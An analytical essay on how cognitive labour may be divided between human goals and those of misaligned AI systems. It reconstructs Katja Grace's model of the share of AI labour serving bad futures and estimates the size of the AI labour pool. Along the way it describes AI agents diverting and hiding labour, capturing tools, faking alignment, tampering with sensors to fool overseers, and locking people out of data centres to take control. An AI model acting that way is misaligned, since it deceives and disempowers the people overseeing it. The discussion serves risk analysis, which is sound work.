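# How AI cognitive labour is divided among competing goals, and when a misaligned system's goals would dominate

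## What cognitive labour is and what machines change about it

Cognitive labour is useful thinking done towards some goal, whether by a brain or a machine. Filling in a tax return takes cognitive labour, and so does walking round a coffee table without hitting it. Until recently almost all of it came from human brains. AI systems now supply a growing amount, which raises the question of whose goals the extra thinking will serve. One worry is that much of it could serve a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want. In *AI*, a short essay on a coming "cognitive labor glut", Katja Grace (2026) treats thinking as a resource like any other, which can be scarce or plentiful and which someone decides how to use.

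A goal is a result that someone wants from cognitive labour, such as getting a child to school on time. An agent has goals of its own and directs cognitive labour towards them. A hired accountant is an agent because, besides keeping the employer's books, they want a raise and think about how to get one. A tool, such as a route-finding app, has no goals of its own and does cognitive labour that someone else directs.

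The software industry uses "agent" more loosely. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A system could meet this definition while pursuing only aims that a customer typed in, so meeting it doesn't show that the system has goals of its own.

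An agent is misaligned when its goals conflict with those that its owners, or people in general, want served. A financial adviser who steers clients into funds that pay the adviser a commission is misaligned in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions and points out that misalignment comes in degrees on any of them. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not worryingly so. Thorstad argues that to cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. A figure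 for how much labour misaligned systems direct therefore means little without some idea of how misaligned they are.

### The human baseline

Each person can do one brain's worth of thinking. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so humanity does roughly 8 billion person-years of thinking a year.

People sell part of their cognitive labour and keep the rest. *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combines time-use surveys and employment statistics from more than 140 countries to estimate how the average human, children included, spends 24 hours. Sleep and rest in bed take about nine hours. Economic activity takes 2.6 hours, or one-sixth of waking life. Averaged over the labour force alone, that is a 41-hour week. The 2.6 hours include time spent producing goods for the household's own use, so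 people sell less time than that.

Hours are a crude measure of thought, and people do not spend all of the remaining five-sixths advancing their own interests. Fajzel and colleagues assign 4.6 hours a day to a category that covers watching screens, reading, socialising and doing nothing. Even so, the five-sixths figure fits Grace's claim that the labour people keep for themselves is a large part of the world's total.

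The human arrangement also limits how much any one person can direct. Grace supposes that the chief executive of a large company might indirectly control a million times one person's output. This is about right for the retailer Walmart (2026), which employs some 2.1 million people. If they all work 40 hours a week, which is probably too generous, the company buys 84 million hours a week. This excludes the thinking employees do in their own time, such as deciding how to vote. Those 84 million hours equal the whole waking time of about 800,000 people, or about one ten-thousandth of the waking hours of everyone alive.

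### Why the unsold part matters

Grace argues that people use the thinking they keep for themselves to work out their political interests, learn about the world critically, negotiate and act on their own behalf. Ordinary people already do this against professional political spin. If the people producing the spin could buy vast amounts of machine thinking, the same evening of reading would help a voter less than it does now.

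A bargaining experiment gives some idea of what being out-thought is like. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price in the market was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Telling a model to haggle hard made no statistically significant difference.

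This was a friendly market among volunteers from one office, and the two sides differed in the quality of their thinking, not the amount. The losers did not notice, which is worrying because someone who cannot tell that they are getting worse deals has no reason to look for better help.

People's ability to defend themselves depends on the labour they sell to others as well as the labour they keep for their own use. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. Soldiers keep some of their own judgement after an army hires them, and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing these people with AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that check.

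*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and unions would lose leverage if employers could replace workers with machines. People need the thinking they still do themselves to recognise when to refuse to cooperate, but refusing only has force if someone needs their work.

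### Four changes

Grace thinks AI changes four things about this arrangement, starting with the amount of thinking available. Humanity has always increased its supply, but slowly. A larger population brings more brains but also more people who want thinking done for them, and better concepts and tools still need a brain to use them. Machines can add thinking without adding people who want it done or needing human brains to do it. Grace compares the change to the move from gathering wild plants to farming them.

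Machines also change how thinking is distributed. Everyone has a brain, which guarantees them a minimum of cognitive labour, but machine labour goes to whoever controls the machines. If machines came to do nine times as much thinking as all of humanity, and one company directed all the machines, the average person's share of the total would fall by 90%, even if people thought as much as before.

AI also adds new agents, which Grace calls "guys". Until now, the only way to make an agent with enough cognitive labour to matter strategically was to have a child. Migration could change one country's population quickly, but nothing could change the whole world's that fast. With AI, anyone with enough computing power can start new agents at will. Grace expects a great many of them, because an agent that can do a job on its own is worth more than a tool that somebody has to operate. Consistent with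 this, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records a sharp rise in the deployment of AI agents during 2025 that continued into 2026, though it defines "agent" more loosely than Grace does.

Finally, nobody knows what the new agents value. Every important agent before them was human and had a lot in common with other humans. Developers don't understand well how advanced AI systems work internally, and testing is of limited help. When Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested Claude 4.6, its outputs so often included remarks that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

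Thorstad is less worried about values. Older worries about AI often involved a system that takes an instruction too literally, such as one that gives everybody tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people want, but much weaker evidence that they share those goals, since a system with quite different goals could give the same answer if it could predict which answer people hoped to hear. Thorstad argues more convincingly that unknown values need not be terrible, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show why the misalignment would be severe.

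### Why the combination is the problem

Grace thinks that any one of the four changes alone probably would not threaten human extinction. More cognitive labour would be "actively great", and a more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. The danger comes from all four changes happening together, because the new labour then seems likely to go mostly to new agents whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future.

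Grace does not argue at length that each change is survivable alone, but we can consider what would happen if any one of them were missing. Without the extra labour, strange new agents would have little to work with. If the labour stayed spread evenly among people, they could out-think the new agents. If the machines were all tools, people would still direct them, though perhaps very unfairly. If the new agents wanted roughly what humans want, it would matter much less how much they controlled.

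Kulveit and colleagues would dispute part of this, because they argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system setting out to seize power. Machines would only have to replace people in most of their roles, since institutions would then have no reason to look after people. They add that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent this. If they are right, cheap machine labour is dangerous even without badly misaligned agents, and disaster does not require everything on Grace's list. On both accounts, it matters a great deal who directs the new labour.

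### Shares, and three meanings of dominance

The pool is all the cognitive labour available in a period, human and machine together. Adding the two kinds requires a common unit. A worker-equivalent is the amount of machine labour that does what one skilled person does in the same time. If the whole pool is *L* worker-equivalents and *Lᵢ* of them serve goal *i*, then that goal's share is

*sᵢ* = *Lᵢ* / *L*

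and the shares of all the goals add up to 1. The question is how large these shares will be, and what would make the share that serves a misaligned system's goals large enough to matter. Grace made a first attempt at such a sum in 2023, for good and bad futures.

One can also count shares of labour by who directs it, and the result can be very different from counting by whose goals it serves. Suppose a misaligned system directs 1,000 worker-equivalents. It spends 950 of them on its owner's tasks, because the owner would otherwise replace it, and 50 on its own goals. Using labour for an aim that the owner did not give is called diversion.

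One agent's goals can be called dominant if they receive the largest share of cognitive labour, if they receive more than half of it, or if they determine the outcome. In an example with invented numbers, 100 units of cognitive labour are divided between one misaligned system's goals and the goals of five human organisations of equal size.

| Units for the system's goals | Units for each organisation's goals | Situation | Largest share? | Majority? | Settles the outcome? |
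|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | The organisations join forces against the system | Yes | No | No |
| 55 | 9 | The organisations own the data centres and can switch the system off | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 19 | The system has locked everyone else out of the data centres | No | No | Yes |

With 40 units, the system's goals get more than three times as much thinking as any single organisation's, but the five organisations have 60 units between them and can win if they cooperate. With 55 units, the system has a majority but still loses, because its opponents can turn off the power. In the last case 5 units are enough, because the system has used them to gain control of the machines that everyone else relies on.

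The numbers are for one system. Ten misaligned systems with 6 units each would together have a majority, but if their goals all differed, that total alone would not make any of them dominant in any of the three senses.

Settling the outcome is also narrower than what safety researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That could happen with several systems pursuing conflicting goals and none of them bringing about the future it aimed for.

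## A model that adds up labour for good and bad futures

Grace's 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* starts with the common argument that very smart AI systems will exist, they will have goals, those goals will be bad, and so the future will be bad. Grace thinks the last step fails as it stands, because the rest of the world together might still defeat a few smart systems with bad goals. She replaces that step with a comparison of how much cognitive labour will work towards bad futures and how much towards good ones.

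She mainly uses "bad future" to mean one in which people lose the chance to shape the long term, whether or not AI kills them. She counts an agent's goal as bad if the agent wants an outcome that people would think terrible, or if it wants all the resources for some other purpose and would leave none for anyone else. This definition is narrower than misalignment. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but its goals are bad in this sense only if it would take all the resources for tea.

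### The four steps

Grace starts with the amount of new cognitive labour. She expects machines eventually to do far more thinking than humans, so she leaves out human thinking and works with shares of the total machine labour.

Next she asks how much of that pool AI agents direct towards their own goals. Some AI labour will come from agents and the rest from tools. Agents will use part of their labour for their own goals and the rest for the jobs people gave them. They may also control some tool labour, as a manager might have the company's accountants do the manager's own tax return. She then asks what fraction of the agents' goals are bad, and finally what share of all the labour serves good futures.

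The talk gives a guess for each part of the two middle steps and a result, but no formula. This one is a reconstruction from the talk:

*bad share* = [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*] × *b*

Here *p* is the fraction of AI labour that comes from agents, *c* is the fraction of their labour that agents keep for their own goals, *k* is the fraction of tool labour that agents capture, and *b* is the fraction of agents' goals that are bad.

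Grace guessed 28% for *p*, 50% for *c*, 20% for *k* and 50% for *b*, and told the audience that she had made the numbers up. Out of 100 units of machine labour, 28 then come from agents, which keep 14. The other 72 come from tools, which have no goals of their own, and agents capture 14.4 of those. Agents direct 28.4 units in total to their own goals, and half of that, 14.2 units, goes to bad goals. This matches the 14% on her slide. About half of the bad labour comes from tools.

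The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other three at Grace's guesses.

| Input | Her guess | Bad share if the input is 0% | Bad share if the input is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, labour that comes from agents | 28% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| *c*, own labour that agents keep | 50% | 7.2% | 21.2% |
| *k*, tool labour that agents capture | 20% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| *b*, goals that are bad | 50% | 0% | 28.4% |

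The capture of tools can change the answer more than any other input, but Grace spent the least time on it and guessed 20%. The agentic fraction, which she discussed at much greater length, has less effect. Turning a unit of tool labour into agent labour raises the agents' expected take only from 0.2 units to 0.5, because they were already capturing some of the tools. If *k* were larger than *c*, more agents would mean a smaller bad share.

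The formula is also wrong in the top row, where it gives a bad share of 10% even though there are no agents to capture the tools. So *k* cannot stay fixed while *p* changes. If agents' ability to capture tools is proportional to their numbers, then halving *p* to 14% also halves *k* to 10%, and the bad share drops to 7.8%, compared with 12.1% if *k* stays fixed.

### Why 14% could be enough

How safe a bad share of 14% is depends on what the other 86% of labour is working towards. Grace doubts that all the labour people direct serves good futures, since people work towards all kinds of things. Someone who writes shampoo adverts, for example, is working neither for nor against a good long-term future.

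With her inputs, people direct 71.6 of the 100 units. If they spend less than a fifth of those on good futures, the good side gets less than the 14.2 units that go to the bad side. If they spend a tenth, it gets about 7 units, half as much as the bad side.

How one counts the agents' other goals also matters. Agents spend 14.2 units on goals that aren't bad. If all of that served good futures, good futures would get as much labour as bad ones even without any human work. But a system that only wants to win its current chess game is like the shampoo writer. Grace said that the fraction going to good futures was hard to estimate and that she had made that figure up too.

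After preparing the slides, Grace built a second model in which the inputs vary across possible worlds. In 27% of those worlds, more labour went to bad futures than to good ones. This is compatible with an average bad share of 14%, because the bad share can vary widely between worlds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of labour serves good futures in every world. If the bad share is 47% in 27 worlds out of 100 and 2% in the other 73, it averages about 14%, and bad futures get more labour than good ones in 27 worlds. If the bad share is 14% in every world, the average is about the same, but bad futures never get more labour than good ones. With that same constant bad share and a good share of only 10%, bad futures would get more labour in all 100 worlds.

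Grace put the chance that the bad side would have more labour at 27%, but lowered this to about 18% because having more labour doesn't guarantee winning. Agents with different bad goals may work against each other. Labour also isn't the only resource, so AI systems may gain little power if people own them and collect the money they earn. She gave no calculation for this cut, which implies that the bad side would fail in about a third of the worlds where it had more labour. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%, and she warned that it might change the next day.

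### How much of the labour agents would direct

Grace gives the most weight to economic demand when estimating *p*, since people want agents that spare them the work of operating a tool. But she thinks customers want only a moderate amount of agency. Someone who hires a wedding planner wants help with flowers and music, and does not want the planner to start mending family quarrels to improve the seating plan. This preference could fade as agents get better, since it comes partly from doubt that the planner would handle the quarrels well.

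Agents could also appear without anyone asking for them. Developers adjust a random neural network until it gives the answers they want, without knowing what process inside it produces those answers. If pursuing goals is an efficient way to do the task, training may produce a system that pursues them. Models that learn by copying people may also pick up goal-seeking behaviour from them. Grace mentioned the Bing chatbot, which was threatening people at the time and looked a bit as if it was trying to achieve something.

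Another argument is that agency should increase by itself, because a system with inconsistent goals wastes effort undoing its own work and so has a reason to become more consistent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, grants that this pressure is real but doubts that it reliably makes systems more consistent. For example, suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they remain circular if the system tries to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally.

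Grace also argues that a system can be useful without being much of an agent. A household robot could follow a huge number of if-then rules that together keep the house tidy, none of which would lead it to improve itself or look for new ways to tidy. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". A more sophisticated one might behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would make plans and forecast sales but would not invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to do that.

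Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think this only works for easy tasks. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some result, whatever goes on inside it. A system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has failed to achieve must have found a route that people had not. They expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. The argument also covers tools that only give advice, because they treat the tool and the people following its advice as one goal-directed system.

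They are right that hard tasks need new methods, but they infer too quickly that those methods will be dangerous. A mathematical proof can be completely new without giving anyone power. Their argument is stronger for goals that other people oppose. In one of their examples, a political party uses AI to place its adverts, and the task gets harder once the other party does the same. Each side then has reason to want a system that will try things nobody has thought of.

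Grace says much less about the other two inputs. She expects *c* to be low if AI systems compete for work, because people would replace a system that neglected its job, and high if they don't. She offers no argument about *k*, the capture of tools, but her earlier essay gives some reason to set it low. She argued there that people with good tools may do almost as well as agents on large, important, one-off tasks, such as advanced science. The time it takes to get out a calculator matters in quick mental arithmetic but hardly at all in a decision that takes a month. People also can't tell what an agent values, so they have a reason to use the tools themselves where trust matters.

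### What has happened to the 28%

By some measures, agents have come to account for a large part of AI use since 2025. OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models, labels each customer's access key as human, mixed or agentic. Agentic keys carried 8% of its traffic in October 2025 and 76% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). If *p* were 76% and nothing else changed, the bad share would rise from 14% to 21%.

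These figures count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and tokens are a poor measure of labour. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from stored text that the agent is rereading, which takes less work than writing it. If we exclude 85% of the agentic tokens and none of the others, the agentic share falls from 76% to 32%, which is close to Grace's guess. That overcorrects, because chatbots reread conversations too, so the true share on this platform is probably between the two.

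Counting only the text that models write avoids most of this problem. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities compared the output of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, with that of ChatGPT. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens for OpenAI's employees, 63% for other organisations and 16.5% for individual users. Only about 17% of active users at the other organisations used Codex, so a small group accounted for most of the output there. The study covers only one company's products, and OpenAI's employees are not typical customers.

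Spending records suggest that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, economists at the payments company Ramp, reached this conclusion by looking at Sunday use, reasoning that agents working on their own would not stop for the weekend. As Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports, they found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. An even spread over the week would put 14% on Sunday, while Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was 6.5%, about the same as its share of token use.

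This is consistent with the other figures. An employee can start an agent on Monday morning and have it carry out hundreds of steps before lunch, which would count as agentic on OpenRouter and as weekday use at Ramp. So 28% now looks low for the share of AI labour that comes from agents in the software industry's sense. But Grace's *p* is about systems with goals of their own, which none of these measurements can detect.

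Switching to the industry's definition would also lower *c*, because it would include many systems that spend nearly all their effort on the user's task. With *p* at 76% and *c* at an invented 10%, the bad share is 6%, less than half of Grace's figure. The rise in agent use since 2025 therefore doesn't show whether her 14% was too high or too low, which depends on how much labour agents divert.

### What fraction of the goals would be bad

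Grace gives three reasons to expect bad goals: good goals may be hard to find, bad goals can be attractive, and nobody knows how to give an AI system a chosen goal.

Good goals may be hard to find partly because goals compete for resources. Suppose Alice wants a party with as many cupcakes as possible and Bob wants one with excellent music. Both could be happy at the same party, but if they have only $200, any money they spend on the band can't go to cupcakes. Similarly, an agent that always wants more of something would have a use for everybody else's resources.

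Whether this leads to conflict depends on how hard and expensive it would be to take the resources. Grace points out that controlling the universe would help a little with finding romance, but nobody looking for romance tries it because it is absurdly expensive and hard. It might be easier for AI systems, but she says someone would have to show that it was easy enough to be worthwhile.

A second worry is that human values are fragile, so that getting them slightly wrong would ruin everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that an AI whose values left out boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment, repeated for ever. Grace replies that people make this sort of mistake when they write values down from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but that systems that learn from many examples almost never leave it out. Human values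 also vary from person to person, and most people would not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe, so an AI system could miss its target by some distance and still be acceptable.

Jenner and Treutlein accept this for one kind of error but not for another. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s*, and let *U′*(*s*) be the value the AI system gives it. If the two never differ by more than a small amount *ε*, the system can do little harm by choosing the outcome it rates highest. At worst it overrates its choice by *ε* and underrates the best outcome by *ε*, so its choice is at most 2*ε* worse than the best. If the error is at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, the loss is at most 2 points.

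But if the system is exactly right about every outcome except one, which is worth 0 and which it rates at 101, it will choose that one and could lose all 100 points. The paper's concern is this kind of error. In its example, an AI tampers with every sensor so that things look fine to the people in charge when they are not. Training that rewards whatever people approve of would reward this too, because people would approve of what they saw.

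Jenner and Treutlein have a similar objection to the comparison with faces. An image generator copies the kind of face it has seen, but nobody has examples of superhuman decisions for a system to copy. One way to go beyond the examples is to search for the image that a face detector scores highest, and the result doesn't look like a face. When the hosts of Hear This Idea put the point about maximising to Grace in a 2023 episode, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she wasn't sure why it mattered. She answered that if the maximised version looks wrong and another looks right, people will presumably use the one that looks right. That is a good answer when people can see what is wrong, but with the sensors they can't. I therefore think Jenner and Treutlein have the stronger argument, provided that AI systems do search hard enough to find outcomes of that kind.

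Many goals may also be too short-term to be dangerous. Grace notes that someone who only wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to start saving for better chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may not pay for AI systems that do. But systems with long-term goals have more reason to gather resources and stay in existence, so they might make up most of the systems left after fifty years. Grace agrees that such selection happens but doubts that it would outweigh everything else. In Hear This Idea, she says one might expect animals with long-term goals to be favoured in the same way, yet people have bred huge numbers of cows, which don't have very long-term goals, because they like to eat them.

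Jenner and Treutlein reply that a goal a few years away is long-term enough to motivate a takeover. They think a sufficiently capable AI system could take over the world in less than a year, so doing that might be a sensible first step in a three-year plan. The longer a takeover would take, the more reassuring it is if an AI's goals extend only a few years ahead.

Building an AI with bad goals can be attractive because its builders don't bear all of the harm. Grace imagines an AI that cares only about its company's revenue. It could make the company rich for years before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly hurt everyone else. People also disagree widely about how dangerous such systems are, so someone is likely to underestimate the danger and build one.

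Even a developer who had chosen a good goal might fail to instil it. A limited set of training examples is consistent with many different goals, which may lead to different behaviour only in new situations. A system might also want something else but behave well because it understands that people will then keep running it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Grace said it seemed an important argument and that she didn't understand it very well. This possibility also weakens the comparison with faces, because more examples of good behaviour would only teach such a system to pretend better. The system could know what people want without wanting it, and GPT-4o's rejection of the tumour plan likewise doesn't show that it wanted what people want.

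She ended up at 50%, which could mean that half of the agents in every world have bad goals, or that training works in half of all possible worlds, where nearly all agents turn out fine, and fails in the other half, where nearly all turn out badly. The second reading seems at least as likely to me, because developers use similar methods. On that reading, the share of labour going to bad futures is 28% in half the worlds and zero in the rest, which still averages 14%. If people spent 30% of the labour they direct on good futures, bad futures would get more labour than good ones in half the worlds on the second reading, but in none on the first.

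### How far to trust the sum

Grace concedes that her model may commit what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who splits a claim into several steps and gives each a moderate probability will get a low overall probability, often because they forget that each step is more likely if the earlier ones have happened. She guesses her own use of the method is fine, but notes that others disagree.

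Dependence between the inputs can change the bad share a lot. For example, *p* could stay at 28% across two equally likely worlds. In the first, agents keep 90% of their own labour and capture 40% of the tools. In the second, they keep 10% and capture none. The averages are still 50% and 20%. If *b* is 90% in one world and 10% in the other, it also still averages 50%. The bad share then averages 24% if *b* is higher in the first world, where agents have more control, and 4% if it is higher in the second.

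An agent that wants something its owner would hate has more reason to divert labour and hide it, which links bad goals to high control. But people who catch agents misbehaving will watch them more closely and give them less freedom, which links bad goals to low control. Bad goals seem more likely to go with high control where deception works, and with low control where it doesn't. Better detection would therefore reduce the bad share more than the formula suggests.

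Another difficulty is that the formula assigns each unit of labour to a single goal. Grace had earlier described an AI that writes advertising copy for its owner and chooses wording that also slightly helps its own aims. The owner gets a full day's work, and the AI gets some influence without any extra work. Dividing that labour into a part the AI keeps and a part it gives up would miss that the same work serves both.

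The sum also gives every unit of labour the same weight. This is partly reasonable, because large achievements usually take a lot of work. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. But an hour spent planning to seize a data centre could matter more than an hour spent on shampoo adverts, or on safety research that nobody reads. If each unit of bad labour did as much as three units of good labour, people would have to spend 59% of the labour they direct on good futures, instead of 20%, to offset the bad labour.

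A share for one period also doesn't settle what happens later. Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, so a low share at the start would do little to reassure them. Grace was less inclined to demand permanent safety. She thought the world had hardly ever been safe in that sense, and preferred to ask whether people were about to lose everything soon.

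Most importantly, a share doesn't show the amount of labour behind it. In 2022 Grace listed the quantity of new cognitive labour as an empirical question that the usual argument for disaster had not addressed. AI systems that were together as capable as a million modern civilisations could probably take over the world, but systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't. She described a future in which advanced AI at first does only a tiny part of the world's thinking, and too little of that AI labour goes to scheming to gain much power quickly. AI labour then grows fast and makes up most of the total within several decades, but by then people have long practice in dealing with its attempts to grab power.

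The 2023 model leaves out the early stage because it assumes that machines already do nearly all the thinking. If machines do only as much thinking as human brains, Grace's 14% of machine labour going to bad futures is 7% of the total, and people would need to devote about 8% of the labour they direct, including their own thinking, to good futures to match it. If machines do a tenth as much as brains, 1.3% of the total goes to bad futures, and people could match it with 1.3% of the labour they direct.

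## The size of the machine pool and whose purposes it serves

Grace's model leaves the size of the machine pool open. Since 2025 several researchers have tried to estimate it, mostly by counting chips.

### From chips to workers

The usual conversion takes the number of operations the chips perform in a day and works out how many tokens this produces. It then divides by the number of tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work:

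*W* = (*C* × *u*) / (*f* × *h*)

Here *W* is the number of worker-equivalents, *C* is the number of operations the chips could do in a day at full speed, and *u* is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. *f* is the number of operations per token, and *h* is the number of tokens the model uses on work that takes a skilled person a day.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI was serving users with the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's theoretical speed as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, so *C*, the chips' combined theoretical capacity, is about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed when running models, and estimates that OpenAI's chips perform roughly 10²⁵ operations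 a day. That would make *u*, the fraction of capacity achieved, about 12%. OpenAI's model GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate from ChatGPT's traffic is close to Epoch AI's central figure of 19 trillion tokens a day. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens, and customers who connect their own software might add a quarter to that, bringing the total to 20 trillion.

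The hardest number to estimate is *h*, the number of tokens needed to do one person's daily work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5 did as much work per token as a person, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 80 million workers. But in tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That makes *h* 0.8 million to 8 million, which reduces the workforce to between 2.4 million and 24 million.

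Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. An older method, which divides the available operations by the number a human brain is thought to perform, gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but these figures differ by a factor of 70.

The 7 million figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have staffed 7 million jobs. The formula also treats one system that works ten times as fast as a person the same as ten systems that work at human speed, though only the fast system speeds up a job whose steps must be done in order.

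### How large the pool is and how fast it grows

In a newer estimate, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI researcher Jason Li calculates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once, using the best models. Each agent could work all 168 hours of the week, as many as four full-time employees work, so together they would match the hours of roughly 140 million to 720 million people.

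Fajzel and colleagues estimate that the average person spends 2.6 hours a day on economic activity. At that rate, humanity works as many hours as 3.7 billion people in 40-hour-a-week jobs. The agents would add between 4% and 19% to those hours, or roughly 1% to 3% to all of humanity's waking hours. Both figures are far below Grace's assumption that machines do nearly all the thinking. But hours greatly understate the work of an agent that writes in ten minutes what takes a programmer a day, and overstate the work of one that spends a day getting nowhere.

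The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs less compute, or 30 million to 60 million using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So the number of machine workers depends heavily on how capable each one has to be.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known argument about growth in AI research effort. It measures this effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The price of a given level of AI performance was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

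The paper puts the difference at more than 500 times in one place and at least 600 in another. Both figures compare growth rates. Growing 25-fold means growing by 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. They don't measure how much research each side does now. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, growth of 25 times a year would bring it level in a little over two years. In the paper's conservative scenario for the decade after AI catches up, growth is only five times a year. At that rate, closing the same gap would take just over four years.

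The estimate of 25-fold annual growth is probably a bit high even for the period it describes, because prices fall when chips get cheaper as well as when models need fewer operations. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Removing the effect of cheaper chips reduces the tenfold gain to just under eightfold and total growth to 19-fold a year, which is still about 450 times the human rate.

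Later measurements mostly support very fast growth. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, while *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports an annual fall of five- to tenfold. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

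But a falling price for last year's performance matters less if customers keep moving to better and more expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The number of AI workers at the frontier will then grow more slowly than 25 times a year, though each will be more capable. The Forethought paper argues that developers would accept slower growth in numbers for greater capability only where they gained more by it. This is reasonable, but the trade makes the size of the pool harder to state as a single number.

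### Who gets to direct it

Suppose for now that AI systems do only what they are told. Whoever can instruct them decides what the pool is used for. People can gain this control by buying the labour, developing the systems, or commanding those who run them.

Customers buy much of the AI labour by subscription or by the token. Companies also give some away, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. But heavy use costs money, so richer buyers can direct more of the labour.

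Developers use a large part of their computing power themselves. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and its own research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Part of the research half goes into experiments and training new models. This is not cognitive labour in the sense of work done for a goal, but it determines which developers will have the best models next year.

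A government can buy AI labour like any other customer, run its own data centres, or require companies to serve it first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before those of other customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government could therefore place priority orders on most of the machine pool, even though it owns little of it.

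An invented society of 100 people illustrates how buying thinking changes the old arrangement of one brain per person. One person owns 40% of the wealth, nine others together own 40%, and the remaining ninety together own 20%. Everyone sells a sixth of their thinking, about the fraction of waking life that people spend on economic activity. Buyers get all the thinking on the market, human or machine, in proportion to their wealth.

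| Situation | Richest person | Next nine | Other ninety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells any thinking | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| People sell a sixth, no machines | 7.5% | 14% | 78% |
| Machines do as much as people | 24% | 27% | 49% |
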